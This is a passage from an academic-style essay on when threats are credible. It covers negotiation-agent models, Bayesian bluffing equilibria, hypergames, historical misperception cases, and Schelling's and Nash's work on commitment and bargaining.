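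Kraus and colleagues make an exception for a *bounded threat*, one for which the threatener has made arrangements in advance that the target knows about. They regard such threats as always credible, and as the only kind worth making against an agent without memory. For example, the digger might have set a machine to smash the lens at noon unless the scan has begun. But if the digger could switch the machine off without loss, it would do so after a refusal, to avoid losing 20. The arrangement makes the threat credible only if the digger cannot cancel it or would lose more than 20 by doing so.

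Their program handles reputation in a simpler way. The target looks up what fraction of the threatener's past threats it carried out and uses that fraction as the probability of execution. Call it f. If neither choice would change how much work the target has to do, its decision depends on the ratio

(value of complying + 1) / (value of refusing − f × (value of refusing − value of being punished) + 1).

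The 1s prevent division by zero. Adding 100 to each of the target's payoffs puts the worked example into this form, with complying worth 70, an unpunished refusal 100 and a punished one 0. When f is 0.3, the ratio is 71/71, or 1, so a target that complies whenever the ratio is above 1 would use the same critical risk as before. It would give in to a threatener that had carried out two of its last five threats, but refuse a threatener that had carried out only one.

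The program's designer sets the cut-off, and the program also takes into account how many extra actions each choice would require. Kraus and colleagues say they found the exact formulas by trial and error.

This calculation gives the target a probability, whereas the logical rule gives only a yes or no. But it doesn't include how much carrying out this threat would harm the threatener. A robot that has carried out four out of five threats that would do it little harm would get an f of 0.8 even for a threat that would wreck its own hand. The program thus has one method that uses the threatener's goals and another that uses its record, but neither includes what the threatener would gain by carrying out the threat after this refusal.

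### A repaired rule

The rule needs only one change. Instead of comparing the execution cost with the value of the demand, the target should compare it with the value of whatever the threatener can still gain by carrying out the threat, and cannot gain otherwise. In the notation used above, the target should believe the threat if it believes that

- the target has refused and the threatener executes → *gain*;
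- the target has refused and the threatener does nothing → not *gain*;
- the threatener executes → not *loss*;
- the threatener prefers *gain* to *loss*.

The target can check a threat by asking whether carrying it out would serve a goal the threatener still has after the target refuses. This is the last step of backward induction. In a wage dispute, saving money is such a goal if layoffs would reduce the company's costs. Revenge and frightening the next target can also be such goals.

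Sometimes the threatener can still pursue what it demanded after a refusal, and then the original rule can be right. Suppose a robot wants another to leave a digging site and threatens to tow it away if it stays. The site is worth 30 to the threatener, and towing would reduce its payoff by 20. If the other robot refuses to leave, the threatener gets 10 by towing it away and 0 by doing nothing. It would therefore carry out the threat, and the target should treat the threat as a warning.

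The original rule can also be right if execution would make the target give in. For example, a union may strike for a week hoping that management will then agree to its terms. Suppose the target gives in with probability s after execution and never gives in otherwise. The threatener should then execute when 30 × s is greater than 20, that is, when s is above two-thirds. The table compares the two rules when execution costs 20.

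| Situation after a refusal | Value of the demand | Gain still available by executing | Original rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more to win | 30 | 0 | Credible | Not credible |
| Target would give in half the time | 30 | 15 | Credible | Not credible |
| Target would give in nine times out of ten | 30 | 27 | Credible | Credible |
| Small demand, but execution would impress others | 10 | 25 | Not credible | Credible |

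In the last row, the original rule has the opposite problem. The demand looks too small to be worth the trouble, so the rule leads the target to dismiss a threat that the threatener would carry out.

A target that has just been hurt will give in only to avoid being hurt again, so the threatener must be able to do more harm. If both sides know that the threatener can strike only three times, it gains nothing from the third strike, because it will have nothing left to threaten, so it would not carry out that strike. The target then has no reason to give in after the second strike and, by the same reasoning, none after the first. A series of punishments can support the threat only if the series has no known end or the target is unsure what the threatener will do.

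### Measuring the strength of a threat

Later researchers paid more attention to how an agent decides which threat to send. An agent often has several available, so it needs some measure of how strong each one is. *Measuring the Strength of Threats, Rewards, and Appeals in Persuasive Negotiation Dialogues* (Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and Tacla, 2020) describes several earlier attempts at such a measure and adds a new one.

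Ramchurn, Jennings and Sierra (2003) say they measured a threat by the states of the world it could lead to. Their method averages how desirable those states are, so the strength of a threat can change with circumstances. The average's implications for credibility depend on how the states are weighted. In the worked example, giving equal weight to a punished and an unpunished refusal would amount to assuming that the threatener carries out its threat half the time.

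*Formal Handling of Threats and Rewards in a Negotiation Dialogue*, by Amgoud and Prade, defines threats and rewards logically and gives a way to weigh them. A target may accept an offer it does not find fully acceptable because refusing would endanger more important goals. According to Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues, the weight of a threat in this system depends on how important the endangered goal is to the target and how certain the beliefs behind the threat are. That certainty is the closest the system comes to a probability that the threatener will carry out the threat.

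Guerini and Castelfranchi (2006) proposed that a threat is convincing only if the target finds the threatener credible and values the endangered goal more than it minds doing what the threatener demands. The second condition resembles the preference between goals in the 1998 rule for making a threat.

Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues turned both conditions into numbers. Every agent has a public reputation between 0 and 1 for doing what it says it will do, and a target finds a threatener credible if the threatener's reputation is above the target's own threshold. The strength of a threat is then the average of two numbers, the importance of the endangered goal and how close the target is to achieving it. They reason that an agent has more to lose when it is about to reach a goal than when it has only begun to want it.

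The main example involves a passenger who missed an international flight because the airline changed its schedule. The passenger's software demands a full refund, and the airline's software offers 20 per cent. The passenger's reputation of 0.8 exceeds the airline's threshold of 0.75, so the airline finds the passenger credible. The passenger has three possible threats.

| Threat | Airline's goal at risk | Importance | Closeness | Strength |
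|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never to buy another ticket | Keeping customers loyal | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| To attack the airline on social networks | A good reputation | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.925 |
| To take legal action | Avoiding legal problems | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.475 |

On these figures, the passenger should threaten to attack the airline on social networks. But the formula leaves out what the passenger would gain or lose by carrying out each threat. It uses the same reputation of 0.8 for a post that takes five minutes and a lawsuit that takes a year. In the logical part of the model, a rule states that the passenger will attack the airline's reputation if it does not refund the money. The rule therefore assumes that the passenger would carry out the threat, which is what the airline needs to determine.

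The repaired rule could rank these threats differently. Legal action is the weakest in the table, but it is the only one that could still win the refund after the airline refuses. If the passenger expects to recover more than the case will cost, the airline should believe the threat. If he is angry enough to avoid the airline anyway, he is giving a warning when he says he will never fly with it again. The social media attack would be credible if he wanted revenge or wanted to warn other travellers, since posting takes so little effort.

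The fixed threshold causes a different problem, because the critical risk depends on what is at stake. It is 0.3 in the worked example but 0.05 if the target would lose 5 by complying. If the target takes a threatener's reputation of 0.7 as the probability of execution, it should comply in both cases, but a fixed threshold of 0.75 would make it ignore the threat in both.

Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues also define a *combined strength*, which is the strength of a threat multiplied by the margin by which the threatener's reputation exceeds the target's threshold. For the passenger, that margin is 0.05, and the strongest threat has a combined strength of about 0.046. The margin is the same for all three threats, so it doesn't change their order, but it can matter when an agent is choosing which of several targets to threaten.

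### What the simulations found

Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues tested their measure by simulating negotiations between pairs of agents. Both agents in a pair used the same method to rate their arguments, which could be threats, rewards or appeals. Agents in the comparison group rated arguments only by the importance of the other side's goal, an approach taken from Amgoud and Prade. The simulation drew the importance and closeness of the goals at random. Each of the eight settings, in which an agent had between 10 and 1,000 arguments, had ten runs of 1,000 negotiations.

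In the first experiment, every agent had a reputation of 0.8 and a random threshold. Agents using the new measure exchanged 37 per cent fewer arguments than the comparison group when they had 10 available, and 47 per cent fewer when they had 1,000. On average they reached agreement in 66 per cent of encounters, compared with 60 per cent for the comparison group. Another 14 per cent ended without agreement, and the remaining 20 per cent never led to a negotiation because the agent that wanted to start one was not credible.

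The simulation forced some of those agreements by requiring an agent that was not credible to accept if the agent that started the negotiation was credible. With thresholds drawn evenly and independently between 0 and 1, this should happen in about 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 per cent of encounters, or nearly a quarter of all the agreements. Without these, agents using the new measure agreed in about 50 of the 64 encounters per hundred where both were credible. That rate of 78 per cent is still well above 60 per cent, but it excludes the encounters in which one side had no credibility.

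Another experiment tested the combined strength. Both agents had a perfect reputation, and the target's threshold fell in steps from 0.8 to 0.55 while the persuader's stayed at 0.8. The persuader won 51 per cent of the time when the thresholds were equal, 90 per cent when the target's was 0.05 lower, and every time when it was 0.25 lower. Most of this follows from the formula, because a difference of 0.05 raises the persuader's margin from 0.2 to 0.25, which makes each of its arguments a quarter stronger.

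The simulations give little evidence about whether a target should believe a threat. They measured how many arguments the agents exchanged and how often they agreed, and the measure of strength excludes execution cost. A threatener that would always back down could do as well in the simulations as one that would always punish, if both had the same reputation.

A further experiment measured how much it helps persuaders to know how much the target minds doing what they ask. Persuaders who knew this could leave out arguments too weak to outweigh the target's reluctance. They sent about 70,000 arguments on average, compared with about 205,000 for those who didn't. Even the less informed persuaders knew the target's goals, how important each was and how close the target was to achieving it. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues assume that agents have this information before they start, and leave uncertainty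 about it to future work.

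## What if the target does not know the threatener's goals and costs?

Targets often cannot tell whether a threatener would gain or lose by carrying out its threat. Suppose some threateners in the worked example enjoy revenge enough to gain 5 overall by punishing a refusal. Call these *willing* and the others, who would lose 20, *reluctant*.

### Types and prior beliefs

This kind of uncertainty held up game theory for years. The target's choice depends on what it believes about the threatener's payoffs. The threatener's choice depends on what it thinks the target believes, so the target needs a belief about that too, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for the lack of progress. According to Slantchev (2014), in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, progress resumed only after the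 US government, which wanted ways to analyse Soviet behaviour, paid for the research that led to Harsanyi's papers.

Harsanyi's solution was to imagine that the game starts with a lottery, which gives each player one of several possible *types*. A type consists of the player's goals and costs, and what it knows about the others. Each player sees only its own type, but everyone knows the odds of the lottery. A player who doesn't know what the other wants is then like a player who hasn't seen an earlier move, a situation game theorists already knew how to analyze. Harsanyi gives the example of a price war between two firms, where neither knows the other's costs or finances, or how much the other knows about its own.

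The target's *prior belief* is the probability it gives to each type before the threatener acts. Suppose one threatener in ten is willing, and both sides know this.

### Threats that cost nothing to make

When the target receives a threat, it can revise its prior belief by *Bayes' rule*. Write a for the probability that a willing threatener makes the threat, and b for the probability that a reluctant one does. Then

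probability that the threatener is willing, given the threat = 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9b).

Suppose that a threatener loses nothing by making the threat or by backing down. A reluctant threatener might gain 30 by threatening, so it threatens, as does a willing one. Both a and b are therefore 1, and the formula gives 0.1, the same probability the target assigned before the threat. This is below the critical risk of 0.3, so the target refuses.

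If four threateners in ten were willing to carry out the threat, the target would comply, but it would learn nothing about the threatener from the threat, only what to do to avoid the harm. Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, considers a world in which observers ignore what states say and look only at what those states value and what they have given up in the past. States in that world could issue warnings but not threats.

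A threat is informative only if willing threateners are more likely to make it than reluctant ones. In the worked example, the prior odds that a threatener is willing are 1 to 9, and the target will consider complying only if the threat raises those odds to at least 3 to 7. A willing threatener must then be at least 27/7 times (nearly four times) as likely to make the threat as a reluctant one.

### A bluffing equilibrium

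A *bluff* is a threat that the threatener would not carry out. Suppose a bluffer loses 10 when the target calls the bluff, perhaps because onlookers think less of the bluffer.

| What happens | Target's payoff | Reluctant threatener's payoff | Willing threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target complies | −30 | +30 | +30 |
| Threat, refusal and execution | −100 | −20 | +5 |
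| Threat, refusal and backing down | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Because the target does not know which type of threatener it faces, no subgame begins at its decision, so subgame perfection cannot test its reply to a threat. Game theorists use *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* instead. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best one at every decision given that player's beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

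If the target refuses, a reluctant threatener backs down, because losing 10 is better than losing 20, while a willing one carries out the threat and gets 5. The probability that a refusal leads the threatener to carry out the threat is therefore the probability that the threatener is willing. A willing threatener always makes the threat, because it gains whether the target complies or refuses.

In equilibrium, reluctant threateners must bluff some of the time. If they all stayed silent, every threat would come from a willing threatener, the target would always comply, and a reluctant threatener could gain 30 by bluffing. If they all bluffed, only one threat in ten would be genuine, the target would refuse, and every bluffer would lose 10. They will mix bluffing and silence only if both have the same expected payoff.

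Let c be the probability that the target complies with a threat. Bluffing is worth 30c − 10(1 − c), and silence is worth 0. These are equal when 40c = 10, so the target complies a quarter of the time.

The target will comply only some of the time if it is indifferent too, so its belief after a threat must be exactly 0.3. Since a is 1,

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9b) = 0.3.

This gives b = 7/27, or about 26 per cent.

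Suppose that 120 of 1,200 threateners are willing to carry out a threat, and all 120 make one. Of the 1,080 who are reluctant, 280 bluff, so 30 per cent of the 400 threats are genuine. Targets give in to 100 threats and refuse 300. After those refusals, 90 threateners carry out the threat and 210 back down. Bluffers gain 30 each of the 70 times a target gives in to them and lose 10 each of the 210 times they back down, so their average payoff is zero.

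If targets differ very slightly in how much they mind complying, the quarter who mind least may comply while the rest refuse. A threatener that cannot tell them apart then faces the same odds as if each target chose at random, with a one-in-four chance of complying.

The targets in these 90 cases were not mistaken to refuse, even though they knew that three threats in ten were genuine, because after any threat a target expects to lose 30 whether it complies or refuses. But if targets always complied, every reluctant threatener would bluff, and targets would lose 30 in every encounter instead of an average of 30 in one encounter out of three.

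### How the prior and the cost of bluffing matter

The more willing threateners there are, the more bluffers can hide among them. The table keeps the cost of a called bluff at 10.

| Share of threateners who are willing | Share of reluctant threateners who bluff | Chance that the target complies with a threat | Share of all encounters that end in execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 25% | 0.75% |
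| 10% | 26% | 25% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 58% | 25% | 15% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

While the share of willing threateners is below the critical risk of 30 per cent, increasing it does not make the target more likely to give in to a given threat. The number of bluffers rises in proportion, so a target who receives a threat still believes there is a 30 per cent chance that the threatener is willing to carry it out. Once the share passes 30 per cent, the target does better to give in even if every threatener makes the threat. All the reluctant threateners then bluff, all the targets comply, and no threats are carried out. Execution is therefore most common when the share is just under 30 per cent, where it happens in more than a fifth of encounters.

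The penalty for a called bluff, by contrast, changes how often the target complies but not how often reluctant threateners bluff. If the penalty is B, the target complies with probability B / (30 + B), which is about 3 per cent when B is 1, 14 per cent when it is 5, and 25 per cent when it is 10. The share of reluctant threateners who bluff stays at 26 per cent because it depends only on the prior and the critical risk. A heavier penalty does not discourage bluffing in this equilibrium because targets comply more often, which makes up for the penalty.

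As B approaches 20, the chance of compliance approaches 40 per cent. Above 20, it jumps to 100 per cent, because the target knows that a reluctant threatener would lose more by backing down than by carrying out the threat, and so would carry it out. Threateners can sometimes arrange such penalties for themselves, as the next section explains.

A reluctant threatener might also do better by asking for less. Suppose the target loses 9 by complying and the threatener gains 9. The critical risk falls to 0.09, below the prior of 0.1, so the target complies even if every threatener makes the threat. The reluctant threatener then gets a certain 9 instead of an average of zero. This works only if willing threateners also ask for 9, because if they kept asking for 30, a demand for 9 would reveal that the threatener is reluctant.

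### Slight doubts about payoffs

If only one threatener in a hundred is willing to carry out the threat, and threateners lose nothing by making threats, the target can refuse with little risk. In other cases, slight doubts about payoffs can make a threat believable even though backward induction rules it out. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine showed in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements* (1987, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1988) that this depends on what the doubts are about.

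They argue that an analyst who dismisses an equilibrium claims to know the game, but any model only approximates the real situation. The analyst should therefore hesitate to reject an equilibrium that is unreasonable in the model but sound in games very close to it. An equilibrium is sound, in their sense, if every player would do strictly worse by switching to any plan that is really different. A game is close to the model if its payoffs are almost certainly about what the model assumes, though there is a small chance that they are quite different and some players may know more about this than others.

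Under this definition, they proved that every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises is sound in some game arbitrarily close to the original, including the equilibrium in which the target gives in to a bluff.

For example, a plaintiff might demand a settlement and threaten to go to trial, which would normally cost him more than he could win. But there is a 1 per cent chance that the defendant's whole product line is faulty, and only the defendant knows whether it is. If it is faulty, the plaintiff would gain from a trial, and the defendant would rather face one than settle and invite hundreds of similar claims.

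| What happens | Defendant's and plaintiff's payoffs, normal case (99%) | Defendant's and plaintiff's payoffs, faulty product line (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant settles | −30, +30 | −200, +30 |
| The defendant refuses and there is a trial | −100, −20 | −100, +5 |
| The defendant refuses and the plaintiff drops the case | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose defendants settle in the normal case and refuse only if the product line is faulty. If a defendant refuses, the plaintiff then concludes that the products are faulty and goes to trial. A defendant with a normal case foresees this and settles, because she would lose 100 by refusing and only 30 by settling. This holds even if the chance of a faulty product line is one in a million, because a refusal makes the plaintiff certain that the line is faulty.

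However, the same game has another equilibrium, in which all defendants refuse. The plaintiff then learns nothing from a refusal, and going to trial is worth 0.01 × 5 − 0.99 × 20 = −19.75 to him, so he drops the case. The theorem therefore shows that the right kind of doubt could support a threat. Different doubts support different equilibria, though, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that the parties will have that doubt or settle on that equilibrium.

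The lawsuit example also depends on the defendant knowing more than the plaintiff about what the plaintiff would gain from a trial. Fudenberg and colleagues recognise that this assumption may be too strong, and they then assume that each player knows its own payoffs and has no special information about anyone else's. Under this assumption, slight doubt cannot make the bluff work again in a simple threat game. A reluctant threatener knows that it would lose 20 by carrying out the threat, and the target's refusal gives it no reason to think otherwise. The target can safely refuse as long as it thinks that fewer than three in ten threateners are willing to carry out the threat.

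Even then, slight doubt can restore a threat if the target can move again after the threatener. Suppose management threatens a lockout, which would cost it 20, unless a union accepts a pay cut. If the union refuses and management does nothing, the union can either go on working, which gives both sides a payoff of 0, or sabotage the machinery, which would cost management 50. Backward induction predicts that an ordinary union would go on working, because it would lose by sabotage. Management would then have no reason to lock the union out, so the union could refuse the pay cut.

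Now suppose that one union in a hundred is militant. A militant union would refuse the cut even if a lockout were certain, and it would sabotage the machinery if it could. If ordinary unions accept the cut, only militant ones refuse. Management then responds to a refusal with a lockout, because losing 20 from a lockout is better than losing 50 from sabotage. An ordinary union accepts the cut so that management will not mistake it for a militant one. Management knows its own payoffs throughout, and the threat is credible because a refusal would suggest that the union is militant.

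It is therefore safest to call a threat incredible when the threatener moves last, knows its own payoffs, and is unlikely to be willing to carry out the threat. If the target has private information about how much the threatener would gain or lose by carrying it out, or if the target will have to act again, an analyst must also consider what the threatener would infer from a refusal. Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish their result from work on reputation in repeated games, which keeps the amount of doubt fixed and makes the game longer. Repetition can give a small doubt much more influence, as a later section discusses.

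### When each side has a different game in mind

In all these models, the players agree on which types are possible and how likely each is. In real disputes, the parties often disagree about this. A target may be certain that the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat when in fact it would gain. Bayes' rule cannot correct this mistake, because a type with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the target observes.

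*Hypergame theory*, which P. G. Bennett introduced in 1977, gives each player its own version of the game. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis explain in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (2025) that these versions can differ in who the players are, what they can do and what they prefer. Analysts who use the theory usually rank outcomes instead of putting exact numbers on them. One side may also fail to notice an option that the other has, as in a well-known hypergame analysis of the fall of France in 1940. Similarly, a target might not know that the threatener can hurt it.

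In a *first-level hypergame*, the players do not realise that their versions of the game differ. Suppose the target thinks carrying out the threat would leave the threatener at −20, but the threatener would really get +5. Each player works backwards through its own version, so the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. The target loses 100 and may decide that the threatener is mad, although the threatener chose the action with the best payoff for itself. Hypergame theorists call such an outcome a *strategic surprise*.

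Trencsenyi and colleagues define an equilibrium of a first-level hypergame as a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every player's version of the game. If nobody randomises, the only such equilibrium in this example is one where the target complies and the threatener plans to carry out the threat. The definition therefore does not capture the surprise, for the same reason that ordinary Nash equilibrium does not rule out bluffs.

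In a *second-level hypergame*, at least one player knows that the other may see things differently. A willing threatener that knows the target thinks it reluctant can expect a refusal and try to correct the mistake first. If a reluctant threatener knows the target thinks it willing, it has reason not to correct the mistake. Researchers can add more levels, but Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at three, partly because people seldom reason beyond that.

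### Misperception in international disputes

In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) uses "misperception" broadly enough to include misjudging how others will react to one's policies. The cases in his earlier article show that such mistakes can affect every part of the target's calculation: the cost of complying, the harm, the probability of execution (p), and the probability of suffering the harm despite complying (r).

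Threateners can underestimate the cost of complying. In the 1960s, American leaders worked hard to make their threats against North Vietnam credible. On Jervis's account, North Vietnam valued reunification so highly that it was willing to fight the war the United States was threatening, so its critical risk was above 1 and credibility was not the main problem.

Either the threatener or the target can misjudge how much the threatened action would hurt the target. Theodore Roosevelt threatened to send troops to Cuba if the factions fighting there raided American property. Both factions thought intervention would help them, so they began to harass Americans. In the 1930s, the British overestimated by a factor of 25 how much damage each ton of German bombs would do. In the worked example, the same error would raise the harm the target expects from 100 to 2,500 and lower its critical risk from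 30 per cent to 1.2 per cent. The British also thought Hitler meant to make their cities his main target, though Germany had built its air force mainly to support ground troops. Hitler did exaggerate his air strength, but British fears went far beyond anything he had done to create them. Jervis calls this *self-deterrence*.

Targets can also misjudge p. Hitler expected Britain and France to fight in September 1939, but doubted they would keep fighting after Poland fell. Many Japanese leaders likewise expected the United States to fight a limited war after Pearl Harbor and then settle. Hitler and these Japanese leaders expected their opponents to carry out a threat, but a much less harmful one than their opponents had in mind.

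China's entry into the Korean War was partly a failure of assurance. Chinese leaders feared that the United States would threaten China if it conquered North Korea. American leaders had no such intention and thought everybody could see this. If China expected to be in danger even after staying out of the war, r was high, and making the American threat more frightening would not have solved the problem.

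These cases cannot show how often misperception causes threats to fail, because Jervis chose many of them to illustrate failures. He suspects that mistakes about credibility matter more than mistakes about what the target values, but says scholars know very little about how people judge credibility. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, separates misperceptions of an adversary's capabilities from misperceptions of its intentions, and the British made both mistakes about German bombing.

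### When a threatener wrongly thinks it is believed

A threatener can know its own payoffs and still misjudge what the target thinks they are. Harsanyi calls the target's belief about the threatener's payoffs a *first-order* expectation, and the threatener's belief about that belief a *second-order* one.

Suppose a reluctant threatener thinks the target sees a 40 per cent chance that the threatener is willing to carry out its threat. It expects the target to give in, so it bluffs. But the target puts the chance at 10 per cent and thinks any threatener would make the same threat. The target refuses, and the bluffer loses 10 instead of gaining 30.

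The same mistake is worse for the target if the threatener is willing to carry out the threat. The target again refuses, and this time the threatener carries it out. The target loses 100 instead of 30, and the threatener gets 5 instead of 30. Both would have been better off if the target had known the truth. The threatener would have had good reason to tell the target, but thought the target already knew.

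Jervis thinks governments make this mistake often. They know that other states' intentions are hard to read, but they tend to assume that their own are clear. British and American leaders did little to convince Germany and Japan that their countries would fight on after early defeats, because they thought it was obvious. He suggests Franklin Roosevelt could have pointed to the American habit of swinging between isolation and unlimited war.

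Misjudging what the other side believes can make matters worse. A threatener who thinks the target already believes the threat will see no need to offer evidence. If the target doubts the threat and assumes the threatener knows this, it will expect a serious threatener to offer evidence and may take the silence for a bluff.

### Mistakes about costs, goals and rationality

If a target wrongly predicts that a threatener will back down, it may have misjudged the threatener's costs, goals or rationality. For example, a landlord threatens to evict her tenant unless he agrees to a higher rent. The tenant thinks that evicting him would cost her 20 in legal fees and lost rent, and that she would gain only 10 from a new tenant who pays more. He therefore refuses, and she evicts him.

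He may have been wrong about her *costs*. If her brother is a lawyer and will handle the case for free, eviction might cost her only 5, which leaves her 5 better off. This error matters here because she gains something from the eviction.

The tenant may instead have been wrong about the landlord's goals. Perhaps eviction costs her 20, as he thought, but she also wants the flat for her daughter and values that at 25. This brings her total gain from eviction to 35, so it is worth the cost. Even if he had known the exact legal fees, he could still have wrongly predicted that she would not evict him.

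Finally, the tenant may have been right about the landlord's goals and costs but wrong about her rationality. Suppose that evicting him really would leave her 10 worse off, by her own standards, but she goes ahead because she has already paid a lawyer and doesn't want to waste the money, which she can't get back either way. If somebody went through the figures with her, she would agree that she should stop.

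People often confuse the last two errors, but an agent with unreasonable goals can still be rational. Slantchev's example of irrationality is someone who prefers peace to war and war to surrender, but surrender to peace. A suicide bomber need not be irrational, even if the goal is repellent. A landlord who evicts a tenant out of spite is rational if she values spite more than the 10 she loses.

When the tenant decides whether to pay, only the probability of eviction matters, and he can treat all three landlords as types that would carry out the threat. Fudenberg and colleagues do something similar in their proof, where they represent a "crazy" player as one whose payoffs make a particular strategy the best. But if the tenant tries to change the landlord's behaviour, the reason for it matters. If he could add 20 to the cost of eviction by contesting it in court, the landlord with the helpful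 brother would lose 15 by evicting him and the one with the daughter would lose 5, so both would stop. The landlord who cannot bear to waste her legal fees might go ahead anyway, and each further payment to the lawyer would give her another reason not to stop.

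## What can make a costly threat believable?

If a threatener expects the target to doubt its threat, it can act before the target decides. It can use *commitment*, which means changing its own incentives so that carrying out the threat becomes the better choice after a refusal, or *signalling*, which means showing that its incentives were already like that. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars of international relations had often confused the two. A threatener that has committed itself is dangerous even if everybody knows it is reluctant to carry out the threat, but signalling can work only if the target was unsure of the threatener's incentives.

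### Giving up the option to back down

A commitment stops the threatener from backing down or penalises them for doing so. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy considering an advance knows the army will have to fight. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) points out that this may be enough to deter an advance but not to compel a retreat. To compel a retreat, the army has to commit itself to moving forward, as in his example of setting fire to the grass behind it when the wind is blowing towards the enemy.

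A contract can serve the same purpose. In his earlier essay, Schelling describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house that the seller would part with for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet of $5,000 with a third person that he will not pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000, including the lost bet, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The threatener in the worked example could likewise sign a contract to forfeit 25 to a third party if it fails to punish a refusal. After a refusal, it would lose 20 by carrying out the threat and 25 by backing down, so it would carry out the threat.

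Such a contract can fail because the third party may agree to cancel it. Once the target has refused, the threatener stands to lose 20 and the third party stands to receive nothing. If the threatener offers the third party 10 to cancel the contract, both gain. A target that foresees this deal will ignore the contract. The threatener therefore needs a third party that it cannot reach in time, or one that has its own reasons to insist on the punishment.

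*Delegation* gives the decision to somebody with different preferences. A landlord who would lose by evicting a tenant can hire an agent who earns a fee for every eviction. This works only if the landlord cannot overrule the agent. Union leaders can do something similar by stirring up their members before wage talks. If the members expect $2 an hour, negotiators who settle for less may lose their jobs or control of the union.

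A costly threat can be believable if a device will carry it out automatically and the threatener can't switch the device off, because the target then has nobody to persuade. The United States used its troops in Europe during the Cold War as a *trip wire* of this kind. According to Schelling, their purpose was to convince Soviet leaders that a war in Europe would involve the United States whether it wanted to be involved or not.

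The target also has to know about the commitment. If it has not noticed the contract, it may refuse the demand, and the threatener then has to carry out the threat. Proving the commitment can also put the threatener at a disadvantage. Schelling mentions that a state that stations troops in a disputed area to show it will fight also reveals their exact location to the enemy.

### Bargaining when threats bind

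In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), the mathematician John Nash put binding threats into a formal theory of bargaining. Each player in his model first chooses what it will do if the two fail to agree. After learning each other's threats, both state their demands. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what it demanded. If not, both must carry out their threats. The model shows how much a player can gain from a credible threat, but it does not explain why the threat is credible, because Nash assumes that something forces the player to carry it out.

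The threats determine the *disagreement point*, which is what each player gets if talks fail. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two players' gains over that point. Suppose that the target in the worked example can pay any amount m, instead of only 30, and that each unit it pays is worth one unit to the threatener. If talks fail, the target gets −100 and the threatener −20. The agreement then maximises

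(100 − m) × (20 + m),

which gives m = 40. Both players end up 60 better off than if talks had failed.

| If there is no agreement | Target's payoff | Threatener's payoff | Agreed payment to the threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The threatener does harm of 100 at a cost of 20 | −100 | −20 | 40 |
| The threatener does harm of 100 at a cost of 60 | −100 | −60 | 20 |
| The threatener does harm of 100 at a cost of 20, and the target does harm of 50 at a cost of 10 | −110 | −70 | 20 |
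| The threatener does harm of 100 at a cost of 200 | −100 | −200 | −50 |

If the players can transfer payoffs one for one, the payment is half the difference between what the target would lose and what the threatener would lose. A player therefore wants a threat that would hurt the other side much more than itself. In the last row, the threat would hurt the threatener much more than the target, so the threatener would have to pay 50 to avoid carrying it out and would do better not to make the threat.

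Execution cost matters here even though nobody doubts the threats would be carried out. It affected the target's choice only through p when the target could only take or leave a fixed demand, but when the amount is negotiable, the player with less to lose from a breakdown can hold out for more. This depends on the threats being binding. If the threatener could change its mind when talks failed, the disagreement point would return to the one in the first row, and the target would pay nothing.

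Even with binding threats, the players must still agree on one division among many. In Nash's demand game, every division that uses up the whole gain and leaves neither player worse off than disagreement is an equilibrium. If one player is sure to demand 60 out of 100, the other can do no better than ask for 40. Nash singled out his solution with what Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, calls a "smoothing" argument. In this argument, the chance of agreement falls gradually as demands rise, rather than dropping to zero as soon as they are incompatible, so each player weighs a slightly larger share against a slightly higher chance of failure.

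### When both sides commit themselves

Schelling observed that if a commitment helps one bargainer, the other has reason to make one too. Vincent Crawford's 1982 article *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* turned this observation into a model. Two bargainers each decide whether to commit to a demand without knowing how costly it will be to back down. If their demands conflict, each privately learns its own cost and chooses whether to stand firm. If both stand firm, they fail to agree.

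A simplified version shows why both bargainers might take the gamble of trying to commit. Two bargainers are dividing 100. Each can wait or try to commit to a demand for 80. An attempt succeeds with probability q and makes backing down too costly to consider. If it fails, backing down costs nothing. If only one bargainer is committed, that bargainer gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both are committed, they get nothing. If neither is, they split the money equally.

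Suppose that q is 0.5. If the other side waits, a bargainer gets 65 on average by attempting commitment and 50 by waiting. If the other side attempts commitment, the bargainer gets 37.5 on average by attempting it too and 35 by waiting. Both therefore attempt it, and a quarter of their negotiations fail, although each would have got 50 if both had waited.

The gamble remains attractive as long as q is below 0.6. Above 0.6, a bargainer that expects the other to attempt commitment does better by waiting, so there are equilibria in which only one side attempts it and both get something. This matches the surprising part of Crawford's result. As Dutta (2011) describes it in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement when a high cost of backing down is unlikely. Commitments that usually fail can lead to deadlock because each side expects the other's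 to fail.

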